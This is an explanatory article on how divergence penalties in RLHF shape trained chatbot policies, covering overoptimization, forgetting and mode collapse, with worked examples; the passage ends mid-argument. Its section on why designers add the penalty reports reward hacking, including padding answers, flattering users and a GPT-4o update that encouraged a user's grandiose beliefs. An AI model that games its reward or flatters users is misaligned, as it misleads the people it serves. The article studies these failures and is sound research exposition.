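# How the choice of divergence measure shapes the behavior of regularized AI systems

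## What does it mean to keep an AI system close to a reference?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system receives a numerical score for its behavior, called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Designers often subtract a penalty that grows as the system moves away from a reference, which may be an earlier version of the system or a state of the world. This is called regularization. The penalty depends on how distance is measured, and a change that is large under one measure may be small under another. Two systems with the same reward but different distance measures can therefore behave differently.

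Given a prompt x, a chatbot's language model assigns a probability to every possible response y and then draws one of them. This rule for choosing responses is the model's policy, written π. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating written examples, and a frozen copy of that model becomes the reference policy, π_ref, which some papers call the base policy. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing this kind of training, instead uses the best model so far as the reference in its experiments.

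The reward is harder to measure. The true reward is what designers want, which is for answers to be helpful and accurate. Nobody can score this for the millions of responses that training generates, so people compare a limited number of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Training increases the reward model's score, which is called the proxy reward.

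Even the underlying human judgments can be flawed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

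### The regularized objective

Write r for the proxy reward, D for the distance and β for the regularization strength. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, and β = 0 leaves only the reward. Designers can also fix a maximum distance and maximize the reward within it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, speaks of a "KL budget" in this sense, after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the most common choice of distance.

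With the usual version, reverse KL, the penalty breaks down response by response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave each summary the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times as likely the response is under the trained policy as under the reference. A response that has become five times as likely loses 1.6β, while one that has become half as likely gains 0.7β. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes let β vary during training, raising it when the measured KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below. Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural).

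### Why designers add the penalty

The main reason to keep an AI system close to a reference is that a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. It still scores very different responses, but no human comparisons support those scores. Optimization pushes the system toward high-scoring responses, including those the reward model scores too highly.

Stiennon and colleagues measured the consequence by training several summarizers against one reward model, with different values of β, and asking people to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences became negatively correlated with its scores. A fall in true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising is called overoptimization, and the behavior that produces it, such as padding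 an answer or flattering the user, is called reward hacking. Lambert's textbook gives an illustration from a chatbot, though without comparable measurements. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet.

Human judgments are too expensive for tracing such a curve in detail, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with comparison labels from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized chatbot policies against the proxies, and tracked gold reward against d, the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, where the model generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, gold reward followed d(a − b·d),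 with a and b as fitted constants. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines.

How far a policy can safely move from the reference depends on how much data the proxy reward was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves an upper bound on the gain in true reward when rewards are normally distributed. The bound grows with the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data, so five hundred times as many comparisons justify about six more nats. The paper's experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tested the height of the peak in true reward but not the budget rule. In the main run, the predicted square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data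 mostly rule out faster growth.

None of this shows that the penalty does more than early stopping would. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference, with or without a penalty, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar reward hacking at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the conceptual point that a KL limit reduces the damage a bad proxy can do but does not fix the proxy.

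Designers also want to preserve what the model can already do. Training on a new task can erase old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) lists preserving prior knowledge as one of the KL penalty's two purposes, along with preventing reward hacking. The best evidence linking KL to forgetting comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained models on new tasks by reinforcement learning and by imitation, measured the KL between the old and new policies on the new task, and compared it with the drop in performance on unrelated benchmarks. A curve fitted to predict forgetting from KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification problem and 71% in language models.

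Other groups found a weaker connection to forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderate on one dataset and often negative on another, though each value was calculated from only six data points. A measure that predicts forgetting also doesn't necessarily prevent it when used as a penalty. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a KL penalty to imitation training of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Weak penalties barely changed forgetting, and stronger ones could slow learning of the new task without restoring old abilities.

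Sometimes the penalty serves only to keep training stable. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on scaling reinforcement learning to a trillion parameters, describes a run without the penalty in which the variety of the model's outputs collapsed and then the reward crashed. This result comes from one training setup, however. Shenfeld's team used no explicit KL penalty in its reinforcement learning runs, and some recent large-scale projects have dropped it too.

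### Four measures of distance

Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages log(π/π_ref) over the trained chatbot's own responses. Training generates these responses anyway, so the average is easy to estimate. It is large when the chatbot often gives answers that the reference rarely gave. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference's responses, so it is large when the chatbot has almost stopped giving answers that the reference gave often. These names are not universal. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) calls KL(π‖π_ref) the forward divergence.

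The chi-squared divergence, χ², subtracts one from the density ratio, squares the result, and averages it over the reference's responses. Because of the squaring, a few responses with very high ratios can dominate the average. The formula below omits the factor of one half that some papers include.

The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other by shifting probability between responses, given a cost c(y, y′) for replacing response y with response y′. In the formula below, γ(y, y′) is the amount of probability shifted from y to y′.

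| Measure | Formula | f(t), with t = π/π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Σ π ln(π/π_ref) | t ln t |
| Forward KL | Σ π_ref ln(π_ref/π) | −ln t |
| χ² | Σ π_ref (π/π_ref − 1)² | (t − 1)² |
| Wasserstein | least possible Σ γ(y, y′) c(y, y′) | none |

As the last column shows, both KLs and χ² are f-divergences, which are distances of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], where E_ref is the average over the reference's responses and f is a convex (upward-curving) function with f(1) = 0. The distance is 0 when the two policies agree, because every density ratio π/π_ref is then 1. If they differ, some ratios are above 1 and some below, and the convexity of f keeps the average from falling below 0. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) works with the whole family, which also includes total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Wasserstein distance is not an f-divergence, because the density ratios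 alone do not determine it.

### A calculation with two responses

Suppose the reference gives response A to some prompt 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and training moves the chatbot to an even split. The density ratios are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. Then:

Reverse KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51

Forward KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37

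χ² = 0.9 (0.56 − 1)² + 0.1 (5 − 1)² ≈ 0.178 + 1.6 = 1.78

The two KLs use the same logarithms with opposite signs, but weight them differently. Reverse KL weights the fivefold increase in B's probability by 0.5, B's probability under the new policy, while forward KL weights it by 0.1, B's probability under the reference.

These differences can determine whether the objective favors a change. Suppose the proxy reward is 0 for A and 2 for B. The even split then raises the expected proxy reward from 0.2 to 1.0, a gain of 0.8. At β = 2, the forward-KL penalty is 0.74, so the new policy ranks above the reference. The reverse-KL penalty is 1.02, so the reference ranks higher. Under χ², the reference ranks higher even at β = 1. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which divergence it multiplies.

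The two directions differ most when the chatbot stops giving a response entirely. If it always gives A and never B, reverse KL is only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, while forward KL is infinite. *ARMOR* describes the same asymmetry in training, where reverse KL penalizes samples that are unlikely under the reference but not the loss of valid responses. If the chatbot instead starts giving a response to which the reference assigned zero probability, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL can stay small.

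The direction of the KL divergence also matters when interpreting the experiments on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL predicted forgetting, while *Towards Continual Learning* found that a reverse KL penalty failed to prevent it. Because the two results involve different directions, they don't contradict each other as directly as they seem to.

To compute the Wasserstein distance in this example, someone must first choose a distance between A and B. Shifting 0.4 of the probability from A to B then gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.4 times the chosen value. If A and B are paraphrases set 0.05 apart, the result is 0.02. If A declines a dangerous request and B fulfills it, and they are set 1 apart, the result is 0.4. Forward KL, reverse KL and χ² each have the same value in both cases.

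### Actions, states and options

All four measures, as used so far, compare the probabilities of actions. For a chatbot that only talks, an action is a response. If a chatbot with access to a command line is asked to free up disk space, it might delete a folder or move it to an archive, and the two commands may differ by only a few characters. A penalty on action probabilities depends on how unusual each command is for the reference policy. If the reference policy deletes folders fairly often, the penalty for another deletion is small, whatever the folder contains.

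A penalty can instead compare the states that the two policies visit, which here are the contents of the disk over time. It usually does this through occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state. Two commands then count as the same only when they leave the disk in the same condition, however similar or different the commands themselves are.

A penalty can also compare the options left open in the world. After an unrecoverable deletion, for example, no sequence of commands can bring the files back. Reachability measures how easily an agent can get from one state to another, from 0 (never) to 1 (at once). Attainable utility measures how much of some auxiliary reward, such as one for printing last year's accounts, the agent could still obtain. These penalties need a baseline state, such as the condition the disk would be in had the agent done nothing,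 rather than a reference policy to imitate.

### Where the penalties came from

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL-regularized objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Reinforcement learning also uses KL in trust regions, which limit how much a single update may change the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much chatbot training, has such a limit built in. The reference in a trust region is a recent policy that changes during training, so after many small steps the system can still end up far from where it started. When Gao's team ran PPO without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the KL from that policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

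The penalty for diverging from a fixed reference came into language-model training through work on dialogue and music by Jaques and colleagues in 2017 and 2019. Ziegler and colleagues followed that work when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on human preferences. According to Lambert, most implementations of training from human feedback still used a KL penalty on generated responses in 2026, while many other regularizers had appeared in one generation of models and were dropped in the next.

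Research on side effects developed separately, starting in the late 2010s. It began with agents that might break something in their environment while pursuing a goal that doesn't include protecting it. Such an agent often has no earlier policy worth staying close to, so researchers measured its effects against a baseline state. They tested the resulting penalties mostly in small simulated grid worlds.

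## What policy does each divergence ask for?

In the earlier example with two responses, the reference, which gives B 10% of the time, ranked above an even split under reverse KL at β = 2. The best policy ranks above both and gives B 23% of the time. With the same β, the best policy gives B 32% of the time under forward KL and 14.5% under χ².

The target distribution is the policy that maximizes the regularized objective. A perfect training algorithm would reach it if the network could represent any distribution. Real training usually doesn't reach it, but the target shows what behavior the objective favors. For f-divergences, a short calculation gives the exact target.

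### Balancing reward against the penalty

Take a single prompt and write π(y), π_ref(y) and r(y) for the two probabilities and the reward of response y. The objective is then

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase for one response has to come from another. A Lagrange multiplier handles this constraint by charging the same price, λ, for every unit of probability. Raising π(y) slightly earns r(y) per unit, adds β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) per unit to the penalty, and costs λ. (Here f′ is the slope of f. The factor π_ref(y) in front of f cancels the one inside the ratio.) At the best policy, these amounts balance for every response with positive probability:

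r(y) − β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ = 0

If they didn't balance, shifting a little probability from one response to another would improve the score. Because f is convex, a policy where they balance everywhere is the best overall, not just better than similar policies.

Rearranging gives a general rule, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, applied to training on human preferences:

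r(y) = β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

The constant λ is the same for all responses to one prompt, and its value is the one that makes their probabilities add up to 1.

*$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* proves that adding 5 to every reward raises λ by 5 and leaves the policy unchanged. This is convenient because reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only the differences between rewards. Multiplying all the rewards and β by the same number also leaves the policy unchanged. The target policy therefore depends on reward differences divided by β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

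### The optimal policies

For reverse KL, f(t) = t ln t and f′(t) = ln t + 1. The balance condition becomes ln(π/π_ref) = (r − λ)/β − 1. Taking the exponential of both sides and collecting everything that doesn't depend on y into one number, Z, gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The odds of one response over another therefore grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the better response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

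For forward KL, f(t) = −ln t and f′(t) = −1/t. The balance condition is r + β·π_ref/π = λ, so

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), with λ above the highest reward

There is usually no closed-form formula for λ, but it is easy to compute numerically. As λ rises from just above the highest reward, the total probability falls steadily from a very large number toward 0, so it equals 1 at exactly one value of λ. That value is never more than β above the highest reward, because beyond that every response would be less likely than under the reference and the total would be below 1.

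For χ², it is simplest to use the halved version, f(t) = ½(t − 1)², whose slope is t − 1. Writing μ for the multiplier,

π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, 1 + (r(y) − μ)/β)

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the halved convention. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) doesn't halve, so its formula has twice the regularization strength in the denominator, and the same β is twice as strict. As long as every response keeps some probability, μ is the average reward under the reference. A response then gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below that average.

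In the χ² and forward-KL formulas, the constant has to be subtracted from the reward before any other step. Wang and colleagues first write down a form that instead applies the inverse of f′ to r/β and then divides by the total, but they replace it. That form works for reverse KL because an exponential turns a subtraction into a division. For forward KL with rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 1, it gives an undefined value for one response and a negative probability for the other.

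### Why χ² can remove a response entirely

The balance condition applies only to responses with positive probability. Whether a response's probability can drop to zero depends on the slope f′ as the density ratio approaches 0.

Under reverse KL, the slope is ln t + 1, which falls without limit as t approaches 0. Giving a tiny amount of probability to a response that has none would therefore reduce the penalty at an unlimited rate, which outweighs any finite shortfall in reward. The same is true of forward KL, where the slope is −1/t. Both target policies therefore keep every response that the reference sometimes gives, although the remaining probability may be far too small to matter.

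Under halved χ², the slope at zero is only −1, so raising a response's probability from zero reduces the penalty by at most β per unit of probability. If the response's reward is more than β below μ, that reduction is too small, and the best probability is exactly zero. Without its max, the formula would give a negative number in that case.

Wang and colleagues state that their rule holds for every response when the reference gives each response a positive probability, f′ is invertible, and zero lies outside the domain of f′. Both KL divergences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence meet the conditions on f′, while χ² and total variation do not. Under χ², the rule still holds for responses that keep some probability. Latham and Moharrami give a formula for any strictly convex f that also covers responses whose probability drops to zero.

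Some training methods infer rewards from the policy, and the choice of divergence affects what they can infer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces each reward with a function of the density ratio π/π_ref, plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In the original reverse-KL version, that function is β·ln(π/π_ref). If a χ² penalty has pushed a response's probability to zero, we can infer only that its reward was below some threshold.

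Huang and colleagues get around this by adding the two penalties together. Their mixed χ² divergence uses

f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t ln t, with slope f′(t) = t + ln t

The logarithm makes the slope fall without limit near zero, so every response survives. To find the target, write t for the density ratio. The balance condition is t + ln t = (r − λ)/β, and taking the exponential of both sides gives t·exp(t) = exp((r − λ)/β). The Lambert W function solves equations of this type, since W(z) is defined as the number w for which w·exp(w) = z. Therefore

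π(y) = π_ref(y)·W(exp((r(y) − λ)/β))

When the density ratio t is large, t is much bigger than ln t, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward, as under χ². When t is small, ln t dominates, so the ratio shrinks exponentially with falling reward, as under reverse KL. Huang and colleagues built χPO, a variant of DPO, on this penalty.

### Example A: one wrong answer and two correct ones

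Suppose the reference answers a math question wrongly 70% of the time, correctly by a standard method 25% of the time, and correctly by an unusual method 5% of the time. The wrong answer has a reward of 0, and each correct answer has a reward of 1.

At β = 1, the reverse-KL weights are 0.70, 0.25e ≈ 0.680 and 0.05e ≈ 0.136. Dividing them by their sum, 1.515, gives the probabilities. For forward KL, λ must satisfy 0.70/λ + 0.30/(λ − 1) = 1, which gives λ ≈ 1.548. For halved χ², μ is the reference's average reward, 0.3, so the density ratio is 0.7 for the wrong answer and 1.7 for the correct ones. Repeating the calculation at β = 0.1 gives the lower half of the table.

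| β | Penalty | Wrong | Correct, standard | Correct, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 46.2% | 44.8% | 9.0% |
| 1 | Forward KL | 45.2% | 45.6% | 9.1% |
| 1 | Halved χ² | 49.0% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| 1 | Mixed χ² | 59.1% | 34.1% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.01% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 6.8% | 77.7% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | Halved χ² | 0 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | Mixed χ² | 0.3% | 83.1% | 16.6% |

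At β = 1, reverse KL, forward KL and halved χ² give such similar policies that it would be hard to tell which penalty had produced a given one. Mixed χ² keeps the policy closer to the reference because it applies two penalties at once.

The differences appear at β = 0.1, in the probability of the wrong answer. Under reverse KL, this probability shrinks exponentially as β falls. Under halved χ², it is zero whenever β is 0.3 or less. Forward KL preserves whatever the reference does often, including its common mistakes. The wrong answer's probability shrinks only roughly in proportion to β, so even at β = 0.01 the chatbot would still give that answer 0.7% of the time.

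### Equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds

In every row of the table, the standard method is five times as likely as the unusual one, just as it was under the reference. This follows from the general rule, in which the density ratio is determined by the reward and a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. Two responses with the same reward therefore have the same density ratio, so their relative odds cannot change.

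Comparing two policies also shows this without calculus. One splits its probability evenly between the two correct answers, and the other splits it five to one. Both have a reward of 1, the highest possible, so only their penalties differ. The even split makes the standard method 2 times as likely as under the reference and the unusual method 10 times as likely, for a reverse KL of 1.50. The five-to-one split makes each method 3.3 times as likely, for a reverse KL of 1.20. Because f is convex, evening out the density ratios in this way never raises an f-divergence.

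GX-Chen and colleagues prove the result for both forward and reverse KL, and Latham and Moharrami's formula extends it to every strictly convex f. Total variation is a partial exception. Its f has a constant slope on each side of t = 1, so several policies can tie for best, and only some of them keep the odds.

This result means that weakening the penalty won't make a chatbot use a correct but unusual method more often relative to the common one, even though the penalty holds the chatbot near a reference that rarely used the unusual method. Lowering β only moves probability from the wrong answer to the two correct answers, which share it five to one. Switching to another f-divergence doesn't change this ratio either, which matters for explanations of why trained models lose diversity. Changing the ratio requires different rewards, a different reference, or a distance outside this family.

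However, the result describes the target policy, which training may not reach. It also holds only when the rewards are exactly equal. A grader that marks answers right or wrong produces many ties, while a reward model that outputs decimals rarely does. Under reverse KL at β = 0.1, an extra 0.16 of reward for the unusual method would make it as likely as the standard one.

### Example B: a rare response with a mistaken reward

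Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one flawed response a reward of 10 and every other response a reward of 0. The reference produces the flawed response once in a million attempts, and β = 0.5.

Under reverse KL, the reward multiplies the flawed response's weight by exp(10/0.5) = e²⁰, or about 485 million. Its weight becomes 485, while everything else has a total weight of 1, so it gets 485/486 ≈ 99.8% of the probability.

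Under forward KL, λ is just above 10, so the other responses together have about 0.5/10 = 5% of the probability and the flawed response has the remaining 95%.

Under halved χ², the density ratio is about 1 + 10/0.5 = 21, so the chatbot gives the flawed response about 21 times in a million. Under mixed χ², the ratio is about 18.

The gap arises because the divergences penalize a large move very differently. Raising the flawed response's probability to 95% would add 9.5 to the expected proxy reward. After multiplying by β, the penalty for this move is about 1.5 under forward KL and 6.5 under reverse KL, both less than the gain. Under halved χ², the penalty is about 226,000, because χ² squares a density ratio of 950,000.

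The result also depends on how likely the flawed response is under the reference policy. The next table varies that probability and keeps the rewards and β the same.

| Reference probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Halved χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | over 99.99% | 95.3% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99.8% | 95.0% | 0.002% |
| 1 in a billion | 32.7% | 95.0% | 0.000002% |
| never | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |

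Forward KL is almost the same in every row because it depends mostly on how much less likely the chatbot's usual answers have become, and hardly at all on what replaced them. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the case in the bottom row, where a response that the reference never produces has a higher reward than any it does produce. The forward-KL target can give that response whatever probability is left over from the others. Reverse KL and χ² are infinite for any policy that gives it positive probability, so their targets exclude it.

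The top row shows the limit of what χ² can do. If the reference already gives the flawed response one time in twenty, a policy needs a density ratio of only 20 to give it every time. The χ² target does so, while the forward KL target leaves almost 5% probability for other responses.

### How far the density ratio can move

These examples follow from general limits. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R.

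Under reverse KL, Z is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so the density ratio can't exceed exp(R/β). Under halved χ², a negative μ would make every response likelier than under the reference, which is impossible, so the density ratio can't exceed 1 + R/β. In example B, where R/β = 20, the limits are 485 million for reverse KL and 21 for halved χ². Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, mixed χ² keeps the ratio between exp(−R/β) and 1 + R/β.

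| Penalty | Lowest density ratio | Highest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(−R/β) | exp(R/β) |
| Forward KL | β/(β + R) | no limit set by R and β |
| Halved χ² | 0, or 1 − R/β if that is positive | 1 + R/β |
| Mixed χ² | about exp(−R/β) | about 1 + R/β |

A stricter reverse-KL penalty can also suppress the flawed response in example B, but it restrains ordinary improvements too. Raising β from 0.5 to 3.28 holds the flawed response to 21 in a million. In example A, however, reverse KL with β = 3.28 would leave the wrong answer at 63%, while halved χ² with β = 0.5 would reduce it to 28%. The linear limit allows moderate changes to common responses while blocking enormous changes to rare ones. If an exponential limit is strict enough to block those enormous changes, it also blocks most of the moderate ones.

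The same limit applies when the reward is accurate. If the one-in-a-million response were an excellent solution that deserved its reward of 10, the χ² target would still produce it only 0.002% of the time.

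## Does reverse KL cause loss of diversity, and does forward KL prevent it?

After reinforcement learning, language models often repeat a few answers where the reference gave many, a problem called mode collapse. Many researchers blame reverse KL because textbooks describe it as mode-seeking, which means it concentrates on a few high-probability regions (modes) of a distribution. Textbooks describe forward KL as mode-covering, which means it spreads over all the modes. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, for instance, attributes the collapse to reverse KL and trains with an approximation of forward KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has overlooked other f-divergences as a remedy. The textbook description is correct, but it applies to a problem that differs from regularized training in two ways.

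### One bell curve for two peaks

Suppose a target distribution has two equal peaks, at −3 and 3, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. We want to approximate it with a single bell curve. One candidate covers only the right-hand peak. Another is centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.16, so it covers both.

| | Narrow curve on one peak | Wide curve over both |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL to the target | 0.69 | 0.94 |
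| Forward KL to the target | 8.31 | 0.46 |

Reverse KL averages over the fitted curve's samples. Almost all of the narrow curve's samples land where the target has half the curve's density, so its reverse KL is about ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The peak it misses barely affects the average because so few samples land there. The wide curve has a higher reverse KL because many of its samples land near 0, where it is 28 times as dense as the target. Forward KL averages over the target's samples. Half of them come from the left-hand peak, where the narrow curve has almost no density, so the narrow curve's forward KL is very high.

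This result depends on the single bell curve being too simple to fit the target. A sum of two bell curves could fit it exactly, so both divergences would reach zero at the same answer, with both peaks in place. GX-Chen and colleagues compared a single bell curve with a model that has a separate adjustable probability for each outcome. The bell curve showed the textbook behavior, while the more flexible model recovered both peaks under either KL.

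The picture also assumes that the divergence compares the model with the distribution we want to copy, but in regularized training the formula's divergence is between the model and the reference, whose behavior we want to improve on.

### A penalty is not a target

These are two different objectives:

Penalty: maximize E[r] − β·D(π, π_ref)

Matching: minimize D(π, p), where p is the desired distribution

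For reverse KL, the first turns out to be a case of the second. The target distribution from the previous section was π* = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, so the reward equals β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the penalized objective gives

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the left side means minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to π*. Training with a reverse-KL penalty is therefore reverse-KL matching to π* rather than to the reference. If the network can represent π*, the best policy is π* itself, with all its peaks.

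GX-Chen and colleagues prove that forward KL has no such identity. Except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, maximizing reward with a forward-KL penalty isn't equivalent to forward-KL matching to any fixed distribution. In forward-KL matching, the benefit of giving response y a little more probability is p(y)/π(y), where p is the target and π is the policy. This benefit grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero for a response that the target contains. With a forward-KL penalty, the benefit is r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y). Only the second term grows as π(y) shrinks, and it is proportional to the reference probability π_ref(y), so it gives little protection to a correct answer that the reference rarely produced.

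True forward-KL matching to π* would mean sampling from π* and training the model to imitate those samples. Sampling from π* directly is usually impossible, but GX-Chen and colleagues note that methods which generate many responses, keep the best and imitate them can be seen as approximating forward-KL matching.

### When the target itself has one peak

If training matches π*, the next thing to check is whether π* is diverse. For two responses under reverse KL,

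ln[π*(y₂)/π*(y₁)] = ln[π_ref(y₂)/π_ref(y₁)] + (r₂ − r₁)/β

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One group of good outputs had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1.0 but was 6.7 times less likely under the reference. Under the formula, the two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation the higher-reward group became more likely than the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The formula also makes a higher-reward output about a quarter as likely as a lower-reward one at β = 0.5, and about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01.

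So reverse KL can keep both peaks, and in the simulation forward KL also kept both at some strengths. A large β keeps them but also leaves more probability on bad outputs. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness directly, has the same problem when rewards are unequal, but it helps when they are tied. If its weight equals β, it replaces the reference odds with their square root, so the 5-to-1 split between the two correct methods in example A becomes 2.2 to 1.

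How much of this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability. These claims are compatible, since a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is lost by the first standard but present by the second.

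The first version of GX-Chen's paper, from October 2025, said that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference, and less on the type of KL. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously states in its abstract that the regularizer shapes the target and also determines which divergence training implicitly minimizes. The type of KL could therefore still matter when the network can't reach the target.

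### Changing the rewards to get a flatter target

GX-Chen's remedy is to change the target by adjusting the rewards. The method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold for what counts as a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one that is likeliest under the reference, called the anchor z. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

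The added term exactly cancels the effect of the anchor's higher probability under the reference, so all good responses have the same target probability under a reverse-KL penalty. In example A at β = 0.1, the term adds the 0.16 of reward that the unusual method needs to match the standard one.

The cancellation is exact only for reverse KL. Under forward KL, the same adjustment overshoots in example A, giving the unusual method 79% and the standard one 15%. In the paper's simulation, however, both penalties produced even coverage. MARA also weakens the protection against reward errors, because its bonus is largest for responses that the reference almost never gives, including flawed ones that pass the threshold.

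The researchers tested MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, they asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded any valid answer equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Plain forward-KL penalties also failed. With MARA, many runs reached a nearly even split while still producing valid answers.

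The second task was creative question answering with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table compares MARA with GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. A reward model not used in training rated quality. "Distinct answers" estimates how many different ideas appear in ten responses.

| Model | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
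|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version is clearly ahead of GRPO, and its lead is small. Semantic diversity, measured by how far apart the responses are in meaning, fell below the original model's level in every case.

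The third task was designing drug-like molecules, scored by the number of different good molecules found within 10,000 evaluations. On one version of the task, MARA found 6,834 and REINVENT, a standard algorithm in the field, found 6,569. On another version, MARA found 5,635 and REINVENT found 5,433, but with a different reward scale REINVENT led 5,544 to 5,353. Across the tests, the effect was large where good answers were few and exactly tied, and small elsewhere.

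### Aiming at the correct answers directly

The opposing argument uses the same mathematics but is that the divergence causes the loss of diversity. Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers graders that mark each answer right or wrong. Without a penalty, every policy that is always right gets the same score, whether it can produce one correct answer or a thousand. A small reverse-KL penalty breaks the tie. As β shrinks toward 0, π* approaches the filtered reference, which is the reference with all wrong answers removed and the odds among correct ones unchanged.

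A real network may be unable to represent the filtered reference. Comparing two policies then comes down to

difference in objective = difference in accuracy − β × difference in KL from the reference

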